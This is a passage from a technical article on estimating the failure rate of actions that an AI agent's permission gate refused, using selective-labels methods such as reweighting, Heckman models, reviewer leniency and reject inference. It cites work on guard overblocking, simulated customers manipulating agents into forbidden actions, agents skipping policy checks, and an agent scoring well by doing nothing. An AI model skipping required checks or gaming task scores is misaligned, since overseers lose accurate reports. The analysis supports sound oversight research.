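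Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 units each, the estimate from the outcome model alone was 0.8 too low on average. The doubly robust estimate was 21 too low, about twice the error with no correction. Occasional samples with enormous weights caused most of this error, but its median error was also more than four times that of the outcome model alone. Larger samples increased the error because they were more likely to include a unit with a tiny estimated probability.

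Dudík and colleagues had much better results than Kang and Schafer. On nine public data sets, the doubly robust estimate was unbiased and varied less than weighting alone, while their outcome model was badly biased. But they had hidden the outcomes themselves, at random and with known probabilities, so their weights were exactly right, whereas Kang and Schafer had to estimate theirs. An operator whose gate approves at random with recorded probabilities also has exact weights. An operator who infers approval probabilities from the past behaviour of human reviewers has only estimated weights, and should report the plain outcome model's estimate next to the doubly robust one. A large gap between the two estimates means that the outcome model, the approval model or both are wrong.

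### Actions that the gate rarely approves

Suppose the shop's agent also proposed 1,000 changes to the structure of the database, and reviewers approved ten. The approval probability is 1%, so each approved change gets a weight of 100.

The log now has 11,000 proposals. If all ten changes ran cleanly, the estimated failure rate is 140/11,000, or 1.27%. If one failed, it counts as 100 failures and the estimate rises to 2.18%, so the outcome of a single action can determine whether the operator appears to be under the limit. Suppose one in ten changes of this kind would fail, so the true rate is 2.18%. There is a 35% chance that all ten approved changes run cleanly anyway and the operator sees an estimate of 1.27%.

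The effective sample size is a common summary of this problem. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it gives roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information. It is about 8,670 for the original log, close to the 9,000 approved actions, but falls to about 1,080 with ten more approved actions.

The doubly robust estimator does little to reduce the variance caused by low approval probabilities when failures are rare. In the variance formulas of Dudík and colleagues, a good outcome model removes one of the terms that grow as the approval probability shrinks, but not the one that comes from chance in the outcomes. For rare failures, chance accounts for nearly all of this variance. If an action fails 5% of the time, even a perfect outcome model removes at most about a twentieth of it.

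Analysts often cap the largest weights or group cases into a few bands of approval probability. In Kang and Schafer's simulation with the wrong approval model, using five bands reduced the typical error from 12.1 under plain weighting to 3.2. They advise against simply deleting the heavily weighted cases, because they most resemble the missing cases. For example, the ten approved database changes are the only direct evidence about the other 990.

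### Threshold gates and overlap

Many automated gates approve every action that scores below a fixed threshold and refuse the rest. Above the threshold, the approval probability e(x) is then exactly zero, so 1/e(x) is undefined.

Ignorability is easy to satisfy for such a gate, because the operator can record everything the gate used. But when x includes the score, x also determines the decision, so no refused case has an approved counterpart. Leaving the score out of x makes overlap appear to hold but violates ignorability. Human reviewers disagree with each other and with themselves, which creates overlap, but they also act on things they never write down, which violates ignorability (a later section covers unrecorded reasons).

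Suppose that a classifier judged the shop's consequential actions and refused everything that scored above 0.7.

| Gate score | Proposed | Approved | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.2 | 300 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| about 0.4 | 450 | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| about 0.6 | 450 | 450 | 36 | 8% |
| about 0.8 | 800 | 0 | none on record | unknown |

These are the same 1,200 approved actions and 60 failures as before. The 1.4% estimate relied on an unstated assumption that the 800 refused actions would fail at 5%, the average rate for approved actions. That is hard to believe when the failure rate rises so steeply with the score.

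An outcome model that uses the score will estimate a failure rate for the last row, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the failure rate keeps doubling, it reaches 16%. If it keeps rising by four points per step, as it did between the last two observed rows, it reaches 12%. Both curves pass through all three observed rates. After including the one failure expected among refused routine actions, the overall failure rate without review is 2.28% with doubling and 1.96% with the four-point rise. The decision about the gate would depend on which curve is chosen, and the approved actions can't show which is correct.

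### A gate that censors its own training data

The problem grows if the operator retrains the classifier on the outcomes in the log. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, describes the most common approach to such decisions as setting a threshold on a model's predictions, then updating the model only on the cases it accepted. Retraining can correct a mistaken approval if it leads to a failure, but it can't correct a mistaken refusal, because a refused action has no outcome.

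*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents. In its design, a model that uses little compute predicts how useful each candidate step, such as a tool call, would be, and a model that uses more compute carries out only the steps that score above a threshold. This gate is meant to save compute rather than prevent damage, but the statistical problem is the same. Each candidate's share of the first model's training data is proportional to how often it occurs times how often the gate lets it run. In the worst case, the model wrongly gives a candidate a low score, the gate stops it from running, and the score is never corrected.

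Wang and colleagues show that softening the gate, so that it chooses at random but favours candidates with better scores, doesn't restore overlap as long as the threshold remains. Softening spreads probability only within the admitted set, so everything outside it still has a probability of zero. The shop would approve actions that score 0.6 somewhat less often than those that score 0.2, and would still approve nothing at 0.8. Overlap requires a rule that can also approve actions beyond the threshold, for example by approving a small random share of them. The weights would then be known exactly, though Wang and colleagues leave open how large that share has to be.

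Wei's remedy is a threshold that starts out lenient and becomes stricter as acceptances accumulate, so that early decisions provide information for later ones. That may suit a lender, who can absorb some bad small loans, but it is harder to recommend to someone whose AI agent could erase a price table the first time it fails.

### Bounds where overlap fails

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, offer a compromise between trusting an extrapolated curve and using worst-case bounds. They split the failure rate into two parts. They use weighting to estimate the part from cases that the old rule had some chance of approving. For the remaining cases, they assume only that similar cases have similar failure rates, so that the rates of any two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them. The analyst chooses L and the measure of distance.

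Each approved case then bounds the failure rate of every refused one. A refused action with a score of 0.8 is 0.2 away from the approved actions at 0.6, 8% of which failed. If L allows a change of four percentage points per 0.2 of score, the refused actions fail between 4% and 12% of the time, and the overall failure rate without review is between 1.32% and 1.96%. If L allows eight points, the refused actions fail between 0% and 16% of the time, and the overall rate is between 1.00% and 2.28%. If the analyst also assumes that the failure rate never falls as the score rises, the lower bound for refused actions becomes 8% in both cases, which makes the lower bound on the overall rate 1.64%.

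Khan and colleagues advise against fixing L in advance. They suggest working out how smooth the failure rate must be for the decision to stand, then judging whether that is plausible. For the shop, the break-even value is 4.5 points per 0.2 of score. The steepest rise on record is 4 points, which leaves almost no margin. The log can be used to rule out values of L that are too small, but not to confirm that a value is large enough, because the failure rate may change faster above the threshold than anywhere below it.

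They tried the method on visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen the featured article at random. They discarded data to imitate a cautious rule that withheld the weaker articles from users who seemed unlikely to click, and then estimated the click rate under looser rules. This is the same task as estimating outcomes under a looser gate, except that they could check their estimates against the full random data. The outcome model alone overestimated the click rate. The bounds with L = 1 were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and with larger values of L they consistently intersected the interval from the random data. But at most 16.8% of the cases lacked overlap, and the data included only five numerical features for each visitor.

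Commands are a much harder case. "DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7" is a routine command that removes one order. Without "WHERE id = 7", it removes every order, which would be a disaster, yet the two texts are close by most measures of distance. Any L that allows for this difference puts almost no limit on the failure rate of a refused command. Khan and colleagues warn of this problem for categories, where neighbouring values may have very different outcomes, and for data with very many features, where most cases lie far apart. The assumption is easier to defend for quantities such as the number of rows a command would change or the age of the last backup, so operators who want to use the method should log those before the gate decides.

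### Checks on a reweighted failure rate

Readers of a reweighted failure rate first need to know the approval probabilities and whether the gate set them by a known random rule or the analyst estimated them. If they were estimated, the features used matter as much as the values. The shop's probabilities of 97.5% and 60% seem high enough for reweighting only because they leave out the gate's score.

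The largest weights come next, along with their share of the estimated failures. No weight exceeds 1.67 in the original log, but in the log with the database changes, one failure with a weight of 100 would make up 42% of all estimated failures. Kang and Schafer treat unusually large weights as a possible sign that the approval model is wrong. If the analyst capped the weights, the reader should also see the uncapped estimate.

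The last figure to ask for is the share of proposals with no approved counterpart, computed with all the information the gate used. For the shop, this share is zero if the kind of action is the only feature, and 8% once the classifier's score is included. Those 800 actions need bounds or new evidence, and anyone whose estimate covers them with weights from the other 1,200 should disclose that.

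## Correcting for reasons for refusal that were not recorded

The shop's agent asks to restart one server on Monday and another on Thursday. The command, the user's request and the classifier's score are the same both times. The reviewer approves the first restart but refuses the second because she has heard that the payments team shares that server, and a restart would wipe out payments in progress. The log has no field for her reason, so the two cases look the same in it even though the refused one is riskier.

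Reweighting can give a wrong estimate when reviewers refuse actions for reasons that were not recorded. Suppose the agent proposes 200 restarts, 100 on the shop's own servers and 100 on shared servers. Restarts on the shop's own servers never fail, while 20% of those on shared servers would. Reviewers know which servers are shared, and approve 90 restarts on the shop's own servers and 10 on shared ones. The log then contains 2 failures in 100 approved restarts. Since all 200 proposed restarts have the same recorded features, reweighting applies this 2% failure rate to all of them and predicts 4 failures. If every restart ran, there would be 20.

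The easiest remedy is to add a field that records whether a server is shared. An analyst would then see 2 failures among the 10 approved restarts on shared servers, scale them up to 20 in 100, and get the right total. The field only helps with future cases. For an existing log, the analyst needs either a model of the unrecorded reasons or a way to compare similar cases that went through different gates.

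### Heckman's selection model

The classic model comes from economics. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed how to correct an ordinary regression for selection, and applied the method to women's labour supply, where wages are on record only for women in paid work. To apply it to a gate, suppose that the outcome Y is an amount, such as the hours of repair work that an action causes. The model has an approval equation and an outcome equation:

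A = 1 if Z·g + u > 0, and A = 0 otherwise

Y = X·b + v

Z contains the recorded features that influence approval, X contains those that influence the damage, and g and b are the weights the analyst estimates. The error u stands for every unrecorded reason to approve, and v for every unrecorded cause of damage. The model assumes that u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations of 1 and σ, respectively. A reviewer who knows that a server is shared is less willing to approve (a lower u), and sharing also makes damage more likely (a higher v), so ρ is negative when the reviewer is informed.

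Approved cases tend to have a high u, because reviewers refused many of those with a low u. Their average u is φ(Zg)/Φ(Zg), where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left, which here equals the approval probability. Each extra unit of u goes with ρσ extra units of v on average, so the expected damage among approved cases is

E[Y | A=1, X, Z] = X·b + ρ · σ · φ(Zg)/Φ(Zg)

An ordinary regression on approved cases omits the last term, which is why Heckman describes selection bias as a specification error. The ratio φ/Φ is about 0.06 for routine actions, where the gate approves 97.5% of cases, and 0.64 for consequential actions, where it approves 60%. If ρ is −0.5 and σ is 4 hours, approved consequential actions need about 1.3 hours less repair on average than all proposed ones, and refused ones would need about 1.9 hours more.

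To make the correction, the analyst first fits the approval equation to all 10,000 proposals and calculates the ratio for each approved case. For those cases, the analyst then regresses the damage on X and the ratio. The ratio's coefficient estimates ρσ, and X·b, which leaves out the ratio term, predicts the damage if every action ran.

For failures, which either happen or don't, the usual version is the bivariate probit model. The outcome equation becomes Y = 1 if X·b + v > 0, with σ fixed at 1, and the probability that an action is approved and then fails is

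P(A=1, Y=1) = Φ₂(Xb, Zg; ρ)

where Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution function of two variables with correlation ρ. The analyst searches for the values of g, b and ρ that make the recorded refusals, failures and clean runs most probable. The failure rate without review is then the average of Φ(Xb) over all proposals.

Models with yes-or-no outcomes are harder to fit and may fail to recover the correct parameters, as Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*. Logs with many features add another difficulty, and *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) develops estimation theory for yes-or-no outcomes in that setting.

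### When only the normal curve determines the answer

The model needs a variable that affects approval but has no effect of its own on failure, so that it belongs in Z but not in X. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. The shop's log shows what happens without one. With the kind of action as the only feature, several correlations fit the record perfectly:

| Correlation ρ | Failure rate of refused consequential actions | Failure rate without review |
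|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.4% |
| −0.3 | about 12% | about 2.0% |
| −0.5 | about 22% | about 2.9% |

For each kind of action, the log gives an approval rate and a share of failures. These four numbers cannot determine the model's five unknowns, so the analyst can choose the correlation ρ freely and adjust the other unknowns to match the log. A modest correlation of −0.3 is enough to bring the shop to its 2% limit.

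If the analyst adds more features, such as the number of rows a command would change, the software will usually report a single value of ρ, but that value can come entirely from the assumed normal curve. The ratio φ/Φ follows a curve as approval becomes less likely, and the model counts any similar curve in the failure rate as an effect of selection. But the failure rate might follow that curve because commands that change a million rows are much more dangerous than commands that change a thousand. The analyst can't tell from the approved cases which explanation is right.

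Balachandar and colleagues describe the unconstrained Heckman model as only weakly identified by its functional form. An operator who receives a corrected failure rate should therefore ask which variable the analyst left out of the outcome equation. If there isn't one, that rate results mostly from assuming a normal distribution.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

A reviewer's leniency can be such a variable. Suppose the shop has two pools of reviewers and randomly assigns half of the proposals to each pool.

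| Reviewers | Proposed | Approved | Failures | Failures as a share of proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 4,250 (85%) | 27 | 0.54% |
| Lenient | 5,000 | 4,750 (95%) | 72 | 1.44% |

These are the same 9,000 approvals and 99 failures as before, split by reviewer. Random assignment gives both pools a similar mix of proposals, including similar numbers of unrecorded shared servers. The lenient reviewers approved an extra 10% of proposals, and failures as a share of all proposals rose by 0.90 percentage points. The cases that lenient reviewers approve and strict ones refuse therefore fail at a rate of 0.90/10, or 9%, compared with only 0.6% for the cases that strict reviewers approved.

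Even lenient reviewers refuse the remaining 5% of proposals. If 9% of these would also fail, they add 0.45 percentage points, and the failure rate without review is 1.44% + 0.45% = 1.89%. This is higher than the 1.40% from reweighting and corresponds to a risk multiplier of about 2.2.

The shop stays under its limit if the last 5% of proposals would also fail 9% of the time. No reviewer approved any of those proposals, and there is good reason to think they would fail more often, because the failure rate already rises from 0.6% for proposals that every reviewer approves to 9% for those at the margin. The total failure rate reaches 2% if the last 5% fail at 11.2%, and 2.19% if they fail at 15%.

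A third pool of reviewers would show whether the failure rate at the margin keeps rising as reviewers approve more. Suppose that reviewers who approve 90% of proposals see failures in 0.90% of all proposals. The marginal failure rate would then be 7.2% between 85% and 90% approval, and 10.8% between 90% and 95%. If it rose by another 3.6 points, it would be 14.4% for the last 5% of proposals, and the total failure rate would be 2.16%. The two-pool comparison averaged the first two marginal rates into 9%, so it did not show the rise.

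An operator who doesn't want to extrapolate can still use the two pools to narrow the worst-case bounds. Based on the strict reviewers' record alone, the failure rate without review is between 0.54% and 15.54%. Based on the lenient reviewers' record, it is between 1.44% and 6.44%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so the lenient reviewers' range applies, which is narrower than the 0.99% to 10.99% for the log as a whole. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* develops bounds of this type by treating the assignment of decision-makers as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the decision.

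Sampling error is also large, because the comparison depends on 27 failures in one pool and 72 in the other. The 95% interval for the marginal rate is about 5% to 13%. The interval for the 1.89% estimate is about 1.4% to 2.4%, even if the last 5% do fail at the marginal rate.

### How a leniency comparison can fail

The estimate of 1.89% depends on three assumptions besides the one about the last 5%. The first is that proposals are assigned to reviewers at random. If the shop sends database work to its strictest reviewers because they know databases, the strict pool starts with more dangerous proposals, and the gap between the pools no longer measures leniency. The analyst can compare the recorded features of the two pools, and a large difference would suggest that assignment wasn't random. But the comparison can't reveal a difference in something that nobody recorded.

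The second assumption is that lenient reviewers would approve every case that strict ones would. Suppose instead that lenient reviewers refuse some proposals that strict reviewers approve, amounting to 2% of all proposals, perhaps because the lenient pool knows more about networks. For their approval rate to be 10 points higher, they must also approve 12% of all proposals that strict reviewers would refuse. The failure rate among that 12% is 7.5% if the 2% never fail, and 10.8% if a fifth of them do. The calculated 9% would then not be the failure rate of any actual group of actions. The bounds of 1.44% to 6.44% don't need this assumption, so they are worth reporting alongside the estimate.

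The third assumption is that the choice of reviewer affects failures only through the decision to approve. Strict reviewers may violate this by correcting a command before they approve it, or by watching while it runs. The assumption is harder to defend for agents than in a bail court, because an agent may respond to a refusal with a new plan. Strict reviewers' sessions may therefore contain more second attempts, which could be safer or more dangerous than the originals. The shop could assign each session to one reviewer, so that one reviewer's refusals don't affect another's cases. It would then have to compare failures by session, and the arithmetic for single actions would no longer apply.

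Leniency is hard to measure when proposals are spread across many reviewers. A reviewer who would approve 90% of proposals in the long run, but has handled only 100, could easily have approved 87 or 93 of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain that a standard regression uses each decision-maker's observed approval rate, which is a noisy measure of leniency. With many decision-makers, this can bias the result, because each case helps determine the leniency score used as its instrument. They recommend UJIVE, a jackknife estimator that avoids this bias by leaving a case out when it calculates the leniency that applies to that case. The correction would make hardly any difference with two pools of 5,000 proposals, but an operator with 80 part-time reviewers would need it.

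### Contraction and the New York bail study

Differences in leniency can also show whether a new gate would outperform the present reviewers. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a technique for this called contraction, which starts with the cases handled by the most lenient decision-makers, because they leave the fewest outcomes missing. The analyst ranks the cases they approved by a model's predicted risk, removes the riskiest until the approval rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, and counts the remaining failures.

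For the shop, the analyst would take the 4,750 actions that lenient reviewers approved and remove the 500 that a candidate classifier scores as riskiest. That leaves 4,250 of 5,000 proposals approved, the same 85% approval rate as the strict reviewers. If the removed actions include 50 of the 72 failures, 22 remain, or 0.44% of proposals, compared with 0.54% for the strict reviewers. The classifier would then have let through fewer failures at the same approval rate. This conclusion would hold even if the reviewers had used information that isn't in the log.

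The technique can't evaluate a gate that is more lenient than the most lenient reviewer. At the shop, it works up to an approval rate of 95%, so it could support replacing strict reviewers with a classifier but not removing the gate. It also assumes that the classifier would refuse the 250 proposals that lenient reviewers refused. The paper tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and presents it as usable even when unmeasured factors affect both decisions and outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls the method heuristic and argues for formally working out what the data can identify.

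Balachandar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues as an example of work with randomly assigned decision-makers. It covers more than half a million defendants in New York City, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random and judges differ in how many people they release. The researchers trained a model to predict who would miss a court date. They started from the cases of the more lenient judges, used the model's ranking to choose additional defendants to detain, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

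In their policy simulation, following the model's ranking could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42% without more missed court dates. The simulation had to fill in outcomes for people whom judges had jailed but the model would have released, so it required stronger assumptions than the comparison with stricter judges did.

### Knowledge from outside the log

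Balachandar and colleagues use facts about the field to compensate for missing evidence. They study medical testing, where a doctor's decision to test determines whether a diagnosis is recorded. Their model gives each patient a risk score that combines recorded and unrecorded information. The chance of a test depends on that score and on other factors, such as screening policy. The Heckman model is a special case of their model.

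They add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the average outcome for the whole population, for example from national cancer statistics. For the expertise constraint, they assume that some features affect the decision only through risk, for example that a patient's height doesn't change the chance of a test once risk is taken into account. They prove that fixing one unknown this way doesn't, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. In 200 simulated data sets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate.

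They then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested received a diagnosis of breast cancer. Setting the overall rate at 2% implies that about 1% of the untested women had or would develop the disease. This constraint made the estimated age trend more plausible. Without it, the model estimated that risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical knowledge.

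Outcomes for untested women were mostly missing, but some of these women returned for a later visit. Among those who returned, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk received a diagnosis during the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This supports the model's ranking of untested women, though women who return may differ from those who don't.

The prevalence constraint is less useful for an agent's gate, because the overall failure rate is what the operator wants to know. It could help if the operator already had that rate, perhaps from another team that ran the same agent on similar tasks without a gate, and wanted to learn which refused actions were dangerous. The expertise constraint is easier to adapt. The shop might assume that the number of rows a command would change affects approval only because larger changes are riskier. If reviewers also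 refuse large changes because they take longer to read, the assumption is wrong.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) infers labels from cases in which experts decide consistently. For a gate, this would mean counting an action as a failure if every reviewer would refuse it. At the shop, that counts all of the last 5% as failures and gives 6.44%, the upper bound. This may be reasonable for scripts that delete a live database, but using it to test whether the reviewers are too strict would be circular, because it assumes that they are right whenever they agree.

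*Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions such as bank loans. It allows for unrecorded reasons by using a shadow variable, which is related to the outcome but unrelated to the decision once the outcome and the recorded features are known. Reviewer leniency is almost the reverse, since it affects the decision but not the outcome.

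For example, suppose the shop runs a scanner over its old proposals, and the reviewers never saw the scanner's results. The scanner flags 80% of the approved actions that failed and 10% of those that didn't. It also flags 170 of the 1,000 refused actions. If its error rates are the same for refused actions, the failure rate q they would have had satisfies 0.17 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), so q is 10% and the failure rate without review is 1.99%.

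But the scanner may flag the same harmless commands that reviewers tend to refuse. If it flags 15% of harmless refused actions instead of 10%, q falls to about 3%, and the overall rate is 1.30%. Chu and colleagues derive efficient estimators for shadow variables and test them in simulations and on real data, but an operator still has to argue that a particular scanner qualifies as a shadow variable.

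### When one classifier gates every action

Many agents have a single classifier, rather than a pool of reviewers, judging every action, so differences in strictness have to come from changes in the gate over time. Operators can create these changes by approving some actions at random, but a log may already contain changes that happened for other reasons.

Changes to the threshold are the easiest to use. If the shop raised its threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 in March, the actions that scored about 0.8 have outcomes from March onwards. Raising the threshold also means that the gate still approves everything it approved before, as long as the classifier stays the same. The new outcomes don't cover scores above 0.85, though, and they apply to February's refusals only if the agent's work didn't change between the two months.

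It also matters why operators tightened or loosened a gate. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. If operators react the same way, they tighten a gate after a week with many mistakes and loosen it after a week with few. Comparing strict and lenient periods would then partly measure how dangerous the agent's tasks were in each period.

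A new version of the classifier often approves some actions that the old one refused and refuses some that the old one approved, so neither is more lenient across the board. The analyst can check this by running both versions on the same past proposals, which isn't possible with human reviewers. A harder problem arises if the operator updates the agent at the same time, because the new agent makes different proposals and the change in failures then reflects both updates.

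An outage can have the same effect as a reviewer who approves everything. If the gate crashes and the software lets every call through, all proposals in that period have outcomes, including the kinds that no actual reviewer would approve. Suppose 300 actions ran during outages and 6 failed. The estimated failure rate without review is 2%. This estimate requires no extrapolation, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

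Outages are also rarely random. Heavy server load may cause both the gate and the agent's actions to fail, which makes the agent look worse than it is. Very long commands may cause the classifier to time out, so the actions that run unchecked are unusual. If the software instead refuses every call when a check fails, as Anthropic's Cowork does, the outage produces more refusals and no outcomes.

Where human reviewers still make the final decision, a change in the advice they receive can help. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied Kentucky bail judges who were already receiving defendants' risk scores. In June 2011, the judges also began to receive explicit recommendations against money bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Cases above the cut-off help to show what else changed at the time. The lenient recommendations increased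 lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases.

A shop that starts displaying "recommended: approve" for low scores could make the same comparison and use the extra approvals to learn how often marginal actions fail. Albright's results are consistent with judges fearing blame less when they could point to a recommendation. Reviewers with that protection might also read less carefully, and the advice would then change which actions they approve as well as how many.

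No published work appears to apply Heckman's model, reviewer leniency or contraction to the permission logs of AI agents, so an operator who tries these corrections on such a log is relying on evidence from courts, banks and hospitals. The nearest work on agent gates, by Zhao and colleagues, instead collects the missing outcomes by continuing the agent's run from saved states of its environment.

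## Judging refused actions that were never run

The easiest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to read each refused action and label it harmful or harmless. At the shop, a database engineer could read the script that the gate refused at step 3 and judge whether it would have corrected the price table or wiped it. At five minutes each, the 1,000 refused actions would take one person about two weeks, while a language model could label them in an afternoon. But the labels are opinions about what would have happened, so the accuracy of the failure rate depends on the accuracy of the labels.

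### Reject inference in lending

For decades, lenders have used reject inference, which means assigning outcomes to rejected applicants and adding those applicants to the data used to build credit scores. Its main variants would apply to the shop's log as follows.

| Variant | How it treats refused actions | Failures added | Failure rate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | all of them fail | 1,000 | 10.99% |
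| Extrapolation | a model fitted to approved actions predicts their outcomes | 41 | 1.40% |
| Parcelling | the analyst sorts them into risk bands and marks a share of each band as failures, here at twice the approved rate | 82 | 1.81% |

Counting refusals as failures gives the upper worst-case bound again. Extrapolation assumes a risk multiplier of 1, and parcelling lets the analyst choose the multiplier. Filling in the missing outcomes adds no evidence, so an analyst who calculates a standard error as if the log held 10,000 real outcomes will overstate the precision.

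In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) argued that, without outside information, a bank can't infer whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. The applicants' recorded features show what kind of people the bank rejected, but not how often such people repay. Any estimate of that must rest on an assumption, such as the shape of the curve relating features to repayment, or on new evidence, such as loans to some applicants the bank would normally reject.

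Crook and Banasik (2004) tested this in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, using data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. They could therefore hide the outcomes of applicants whom a stricter lender would have refused, then check the results. Reweighting tended to make the scores worse, and extrapolation made almost no difference. Kozodoi and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, reported gains from labelling only a selected subset of the rejected applicants. They could verify this because their lender had accepted a sample of customers without scoring them.

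These tests mostly measure how well a score ranks applicants. An operator needs the overall failure rate, and an estimate of that rate can be badly wrong even when the ranking is good.

Labelling an agent's actions is more promising than labelling loan applicants in one respect, because a command often contains most of what determines its effect, while a loan file doesn't show whether the applicant will lose their job next year. An engineer who reads a deletion command without a "WHERE" clause knows that it will empty the table. This counts as outside information in Hand and Henley's sense, as long as the engineer does more than repeat the gate's verdict. The shop should therefore hide the gate's decision from the labellers and mix in some approved actions with known outcomes as a check.

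### How many refused actions were harmful

The retail benchmark *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the gate. It pairs simulated customers who try to talk an agent into forbidden actions with others who make legitimate requests. For each legitimate task, the researchers recorded which tool calls the store's policy authorises, so they could check whether a blocked call was allowed.

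The study compared two gates. Tool-Guard runs fixed checks that developers wrote from the policy. Policy-Guard uses a language model that reads the policy, the conversation and a checklist for each tool. For each gate, the comparison used 1,242 legitimate sessions across six agents.

| Blocked calls in legitimate sessions | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Not authorised | 32 | 52 |
| Authorised, and passed later in the session | 0 | 175 |
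| Authorised, and never approved | 0 | 147 |
| Total | 32 | 374 |

Every call that Tool-Guard blocked was unauthorised, but 322 of the 374 calls that Policy-Guard blocked (86%) were authorised. If an action fails exactly when it is unauthorised, 1,000 actions refused by a gate like Tool-Guard would all fail if run, and the failure rate without review would be 10.99%. With Policy-Guard's proportions, about 139 would fail, and the rate would be 2.38%. Neither rate applies directly to a real shop, because the counts exclude sessions with manipulative customers and an authorised deletion can still destroy the only copy of a file.

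The 175 calls that passed later need no label. Policy-Guard held them until the agent completed a step such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and then let them run. An analyst should match refusals to later approvals of the same call before labelling anything, to avoid counting one proposal twice and guessing an outcome that is already on record. The match is only safe if nothing relevant changed between the refusal and the approval.

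Authorisation labels also show how much a gate hinders the completion of tasks. The 147 calls that Policy-Guard never approved occurred in 101 sessions, and the agent failed to complete the task in 100 of those sessions.

*POLAR* had no such labels for its 1,745 blocked decisions, and its measure of task success couldn't replace them. On one agent's airline tasks, the full gate raised the average score by 0.080, and a version that refused almost every change raised it by 0.087. An agent can score well by doing nothing on tasks where the booking should stay as it is, so the full gate's gain doesn't show that it can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

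### Agreement among experts

When experts nearly always agree, their decisions may serve as labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes first fitting a model of those decisions. Where the estimated chance of observing an outcome is below a small cutoff (5% in the paper's experiments), the analyst records the experts' implied prediction as the outcome. Elsewhere, the analyst uses the observed outcomes, with inverse probability weights if needed. This method supplies labels where overlap fails and weighting can't help.

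The paper tried this on referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. The added labels did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because workers dismissed few referrals with near certainty. The paper also built a version of the data with partly artificial outcomes, which made the workers' confident dismissals correct by design. A model trained only on observed outcomes in this version did badly on the dismissed referrals, and testing it only on observed outcomes didn't reveal the problem.

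An operator should be careful about copying this method, because the hotline lacks outcomes for referrals that workers thought safe, while the operator lacks them for actions that reviewers thought risky. If hotline workers investigate at the slightest suspicion, a referral that they all dismiss is probably safe. Reviewers of an agent's actions refuse at the slightest suspicion, so an action that they all refuse may still be unlikely to do damage. Suppose the shop's reviewers always refuse scripts for the live database, and each script has a one in ten chance of doing damage. Using their decisions as labels would count 100 refused scripts as 100 failures, while running them would cause about ten. Asking the reviewers how likely each action is to do damage is better than inferring it from their refusals.

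Reviewers can also agree because they share false beliefs or biases, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* warns that observed data alone can't rule this out. Its method estimates how strongly each expert's past decisions influence a model's prediction. This gives a way to check whether apparent agreement rests on many experts or on one or two, even if only one expert judged each case.

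That check doesn't detect errors that reviewers make for the same reason. If 20 reviewers all follow a rule in the shop's handbook to refuse live database scripts, their judgments count as only one opinion. The same is true if they all see the same risk score. Agreement is better evidence when the reviewers work from different information and have seen the results of similar actions. Engineers who have restored deleted tables can judge deletions well, but they may have no relevant experience with a payments tool and may all refuse its calls for that reason.

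### Labels from a model

Having a language model do the labelling removes the cost of expert time and adds another source of error. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that two graders who pass everything agree on every case and detect nothing. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

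Expected agreement is the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. In Jarmak's example, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Chance would give 82 agreements, so kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.44. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because graders can share an interpretation that other experts would reject.

The choice of model to write the checking program can change the result considerably. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, had two models write programs that search an agent's sessions for policy checks it skipped. One of the researchers labelled about 400 sessions from two agents by hand and found skipped checks in 7% of each agent's sessions. The first model's program also gave 7% for both agents, while the second's gave 17% for one and 20% for the other. Both programs caught every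 real case, but more than half of the second program's reports were false.

False alarms matter so much because most cases are harmless. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 1,000 refused actions would really fail, and that a model flags 80% of those but also 15% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 + 135 = 215 actions. Counting every flagged action as a failure gives a failure rate without review of 3.14%, when the true rate is 1.99%.

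### Correcting many labels with a few outcomes

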